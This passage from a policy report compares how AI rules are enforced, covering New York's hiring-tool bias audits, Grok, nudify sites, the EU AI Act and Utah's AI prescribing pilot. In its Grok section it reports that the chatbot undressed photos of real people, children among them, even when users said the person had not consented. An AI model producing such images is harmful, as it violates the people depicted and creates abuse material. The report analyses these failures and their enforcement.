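Job applicants are in much the same position as that suspect, because a rejected applicant rarely learns why. New York City tried to address this with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

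The audit is simple arithmetic. For each group of candidates, the auditor divides the share whom the tool selects by the share it selects from the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool picks 40 percent of the men who apply and 30 percent of the women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, although anyone who wanted to sue for discrimination could use the published ratio as evidence.

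For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because many may not use such tools and the law covers only a tool that largely replaces human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does, and outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

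The state's comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports.

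Complaints did not make up for the weak inspections. The responsible department received only two in the law's first two years, and most of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department kept incomplete records and did little to look for violations on its own. The department has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

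The fines look respectable on paper. An employer can owe up to $500 for the first day of a violation and $1,500 for each day after that, so a month comes to as much as

500 + 29 × 1,500 = $44,000

But an employer deciding whether to comply will consider the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the city spots one violation in 17, the expected fine for that month is about $2,600, assuming the city reviews the company at all. Competent inspections would help more than doubling the fine.

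An older law worked better in at least one case. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company whose software, according to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000. A rejected applicant had exposed the problem by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview. Most people don't think of trying that, and it would not reveal a subtler bias. Consumer Reports also mentions a journalist who took an automated interview entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for her English. An applicant who had answered in English and scored 4 would not have known that the score was meaningless.

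### Grok

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X discovered that they could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok, xAI's chatbot, digitally undress that person. Some of the people in the photographs were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample of Grok's output over 11 days.

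On January 9, 2026, X limited Grok's image feature to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation the following Monday. Within days, X said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. The European Commission opened its own investigation before the end of the month. xAI could make these changes quickly because it controls the computers Grok runs on.

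It didn't fix the problem completely. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok still produced sexualised pictures even when users said outright that the person had not consented. By October, X had repaired its age checks so that under-18s and unverified users could no longer see pornography. Nine months into its investigation, Ofcom was still deciding whether the company had broken the law on illegal content.

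Vergnolle blames neglect more than technical difficulty. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Vergnolle thinks the Commission has always had enough power to act, and that a new ban will achieve little if the Commission doesn't use existing laws. That investigation was also still open in December.

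Prosecutors moved faster against individual users. Police have arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases because X had reported them, according to the technology blog Techdirt. Victims are suing xAI over the images, and in July xAI sued a user. No developer had taken a user to court for breaking its terms when Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, so developers may be becoming less reluctant to sue.

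These arrests are the kind of enforcement Matt Perault of a16z called for when he argued for punishing conduct regardless of the tool used. They depended on accounts and records that xAI and X held, and someone who makes the same images at home with a downloaded model leaves no such records.

### Nudify sites and downloaded models

Hundreds of small websites and apps, often called nudifiers, exist only to make fake nudes, most of which don't come from well-known chatbots. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of these sites, which had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. He used California's unfair competition law, which the state has now also used against OpenAI. At first he had to sue many of the operators under placeholder names because nobody knew who they were. By June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable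 in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fake ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month, according to Newsroom America, and in September it published advice for victims, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against a platform under the act yet.

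The act deals with images after somebody has made them. Minnesota went further and banned the technology itself. xAI sued in July to block that law as unconstitutional. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks Grok and the nudifiers deserve public contempt, but he agrees with xAI because he believes the law is so broadly worded that it clearly violates the First Amendment.

An amendment to the AI Act made nudifiers illegal throughout the European Union on December 2, 2026. The ban covers any AI system that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and violators face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first morning. They had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October.

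Many of the sites ask users to tick a box confirming that the person in the photograph has consented. To check for other safeguards, Mantzarlis uploaded a realistic picture of a nonexistent woman or man to ten sites. None refused it because of what it showed. Eight began undressing the figure without asking for payment, and six delivered a nude picture for free.

Only one leading site, which operated under Estonian law, appears to have come down, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to call the ban a failure, though companies had known the date since the summer. The national regulators that have to enforce it are not equally ready. Germany's has more than 40 new posts for its AI work, according to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). Austria had not yet named a regulator, according to Die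 Grünen's *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from a party that campaigned for the ban.

At least two of the sites sent users' photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Under EU rules, a person who strips the safeguards from an open model counts as the maker of a new system and is fully liable for it. Köver notes that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned against holding the original developers responsible for every possible abuse, because that could leave the market to a few big companies.

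That is a fair way to assign blame, but it helps only if the authorities can find the person who altered the model. They can pursue a website through the companies that provide its domain name, hosting, payment processing and, usually, advertising. Mantzarlis found that the nudifiers relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and that the platform behind one of them was advertising on Meta's services. The Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop the tools from spreading. MrDeepFakes, then the best-known site for fake pornography, shut down in May 2025 after a supplier it depended on withdrew its service.

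None of this works against someone who runs an image model on a home computer and shares the results in a private chat, because no company controls how a downloaded tool is used. The company behind Grok does have that control, and the regulators' main problem has been getting the company to use it.

### Leaving it to the victim

In October, before the ban took effect, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (*Targeted and Ignored*, 2026). They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with fake pornography. That is about one in six of the Parliament's women. Manipulated images of only eight of the 50 were online at the time. For the others, the evidence was often less direct, such as a page showing a politician's portrait and biography beside a link to a nudifier.

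Shultz and colleagues think European law fails these women because it applies only after the harm, relies on victims to find and report the images, and puts its strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the images are on small sites, often offshore. They want regulators to search for the images, and payment companies, app stores and hosts to be legally required to check whom they serve.

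Members of the European Parliament have staff, lawyers and easy access to journalists. If they can't keep up with the sites, a schoolgirl has very little chance.

### The AI Act's other bans and the delay

The nudifier ban was added to a list of forbidden practices that has applied since February 2025. The list also includes inferring people's emotions at work or school, scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database, as Clearview has done. Regulators have been able to impose fines since August 2025.

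No regulator appears to have fined anyone under these bans so far. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announces that the Danish agency has completed its first inspections, some of them in telemarketing. Some companies probably dropped forbidden practices before any inspection. Many of the practices were also already rare in Europe, so the absence of fines could mean that the bans work or that there was little to prohibit.

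The Act's largest set of rules on use, the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education, migration and biometrics, has not yet taken effect. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in the summer the EU postponed them until December 2, 2027, and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into products such as toys and lifts, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An employer in Berlin can therefore use the same kind of screening tool as one in New York for another year without following the Act's detailed rules, although European discrimination and privacy laws already apply.

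### Approving a use in advance

A rule on use can apply before any harm occurs. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the AI may choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decision afterwards, and from then on doctors check a weekly sample.

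Utah knows who is using the AI, what for and on which patients, and it can stop the pilot if something goes wrong. It has this oversight without any rule about how much computation the underlying model took. In effect, the state has limited the use early without limiting the capability, which people on either side of the argument about timing could support.

A hundred patients can reveal only common mistakes. If an event never occurs in n independent cases, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below roughly 3/n. A perfect record over 100 patients would therefore rule out an error rate above about 3 percent, and one over 500 a rate above 0.6 percent. That is probably enough for acne cream, but far from enough for a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand.

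This approach also depends on the company wanting permission. Nolla needs the state's approval because prescribing without a licence is illegal and pharmacies would reject its prescriptions. A company that runs a nudifier has no reason to apply, because it doesn't need anyone's approval to operate.

### What predicts enforcement

Enforcement in these cases worked best when the authorities or the victims could identify the user, the victims knew about the harm, somebody had both the right and a reason to sue, and the defendant had money or managers within a court's reach.

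| Case | Identifiable user | Victims who knew | Someone able to act | Defendant within reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook in Illinois | Yes | Yes, the site suggested their names | Every user | Yes | Paid $650 million |
| Clearview in Europe | Yes | Some, after asking for their data | Regulators | No | No fine paid by April 2025 |
| Rite Aid | Yes | Some, when staff stopped them | FTC | Yes | Five-year ban, no fine |
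| New York hiring tools | Only if employers disclose them | Rarely | Mainly the city | Yes | City missed most potential violations |
| Grok | Often, from account records | Often, as the images were public | Regulators, police and victims | Yes | Quick but incomplete changes, some arrests |
| Nudify sites | Seldom | Often only once an image spreads | Regulators and prosecutors | Seldom | Some sites closed, most leading ones still up |

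Six cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and people wrote about all six because something had gone wrong. Comparing them in pairs is still informative. Clearview did similar things to people in Illinois and in France, and the biggest difference was whether a court had power over it. Illinois and Texas had similar laws, but only Illinois let ordinary people sue, and its law led to cases seven years earlier.

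A problem can remain only partly solved even when all four conditions hold, as happened with Grok. None of the conditions concerns whether the person harmed receives anything. Rite Aid's customers, for example, received no money from the FTC's settlement.

Applied to Heron, the conditions predict that a fraudster's victims will know they lost money but not who took it. They also predict that a police force searching old recordings for faces will receive no complaints, because the people it finds won't know they were found. The worst uses by governments tend to fail several conditions at once, because a government can keep the use secret and its own laws often exempt it from being sued.

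Rules on capability avoid some of these difficulties. There are only a few leading developers, everyone knows who they are, and a regulator can question one before anyone is harmed. But these rules depend just as much on jurisdiction. California can subpoena OpenAI, but it would have great trouble subpoenaing a developer in Hangzhou.

### Comparing the two kinds of rule

Any comparison must account for how new capability-based rules are. California's has been in force for 11 months, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of the largest models for only four. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) dates the first real test of the EU rules to October. The Illinois act had no visible results at the same age, and someone judging it in 2014 would have concluded that it had no practical effect.

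When either kind of rule deters someone, there is rarely a record of it. A supermarket that decides against face-recognition cameras after reading about Rite Aid has no reason to announce it. Sony's robot dog is an exception, because anyone who tries to order one in Chicago will find that Sony won't sell it there.

A rule's trigger is only one reason for the differences in speed. The export-control order against Fable and Mythos took effect within hours because an official could issue it without going to court and Anthropic ran the models itself. Grok changed within about two weeks for a similar reason, although the rules in that case concerned use. The cases that took years went through the courts or a long investigation, as California's suit against OpenAI probably will.

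Enforcement also depends on staffing. The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 people when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is a small team to examine perhaps a dozen developers of very complicated models. Germany's regulator has slightly more new posts and must police every company in the country that uses AI in a forbidden way.

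| | Capability-based rules | Use-based rules |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours for the order on Fable and Mythos; no known penalty yet under the European or Californian rules | Days for Grok's first changes; about six years from the suit against Facebook to an approved settlement |
| Orders obeyed | Anthropic complied the same day | Mixed: Rite Aid accepted its ban, Clearview ignored European orders |
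| Money collected | None known under rules on models; over $140 million agreed in one export case about chip-design software | $650 million from Facebook in Illinois and $1.4 billion agreed with Texas; nothing from Clearview's European fines by April 2025 |
| Conduct changed | Two models withdrawn for over two weeks; more published safety plans, some of which predate the laws | Facebook switched off face recognition and Detroit changed its arrest rules; most leading nudifiers carried on |
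| Reach over states | Bind developers, and have not yet limited a government's own use | Weak, with wide exemptions, though individuals have won cases against police |
| Reach over open-weight models | Strong before release, very little afterwards | Can reach a known person or website using a copy, but seldom private use |
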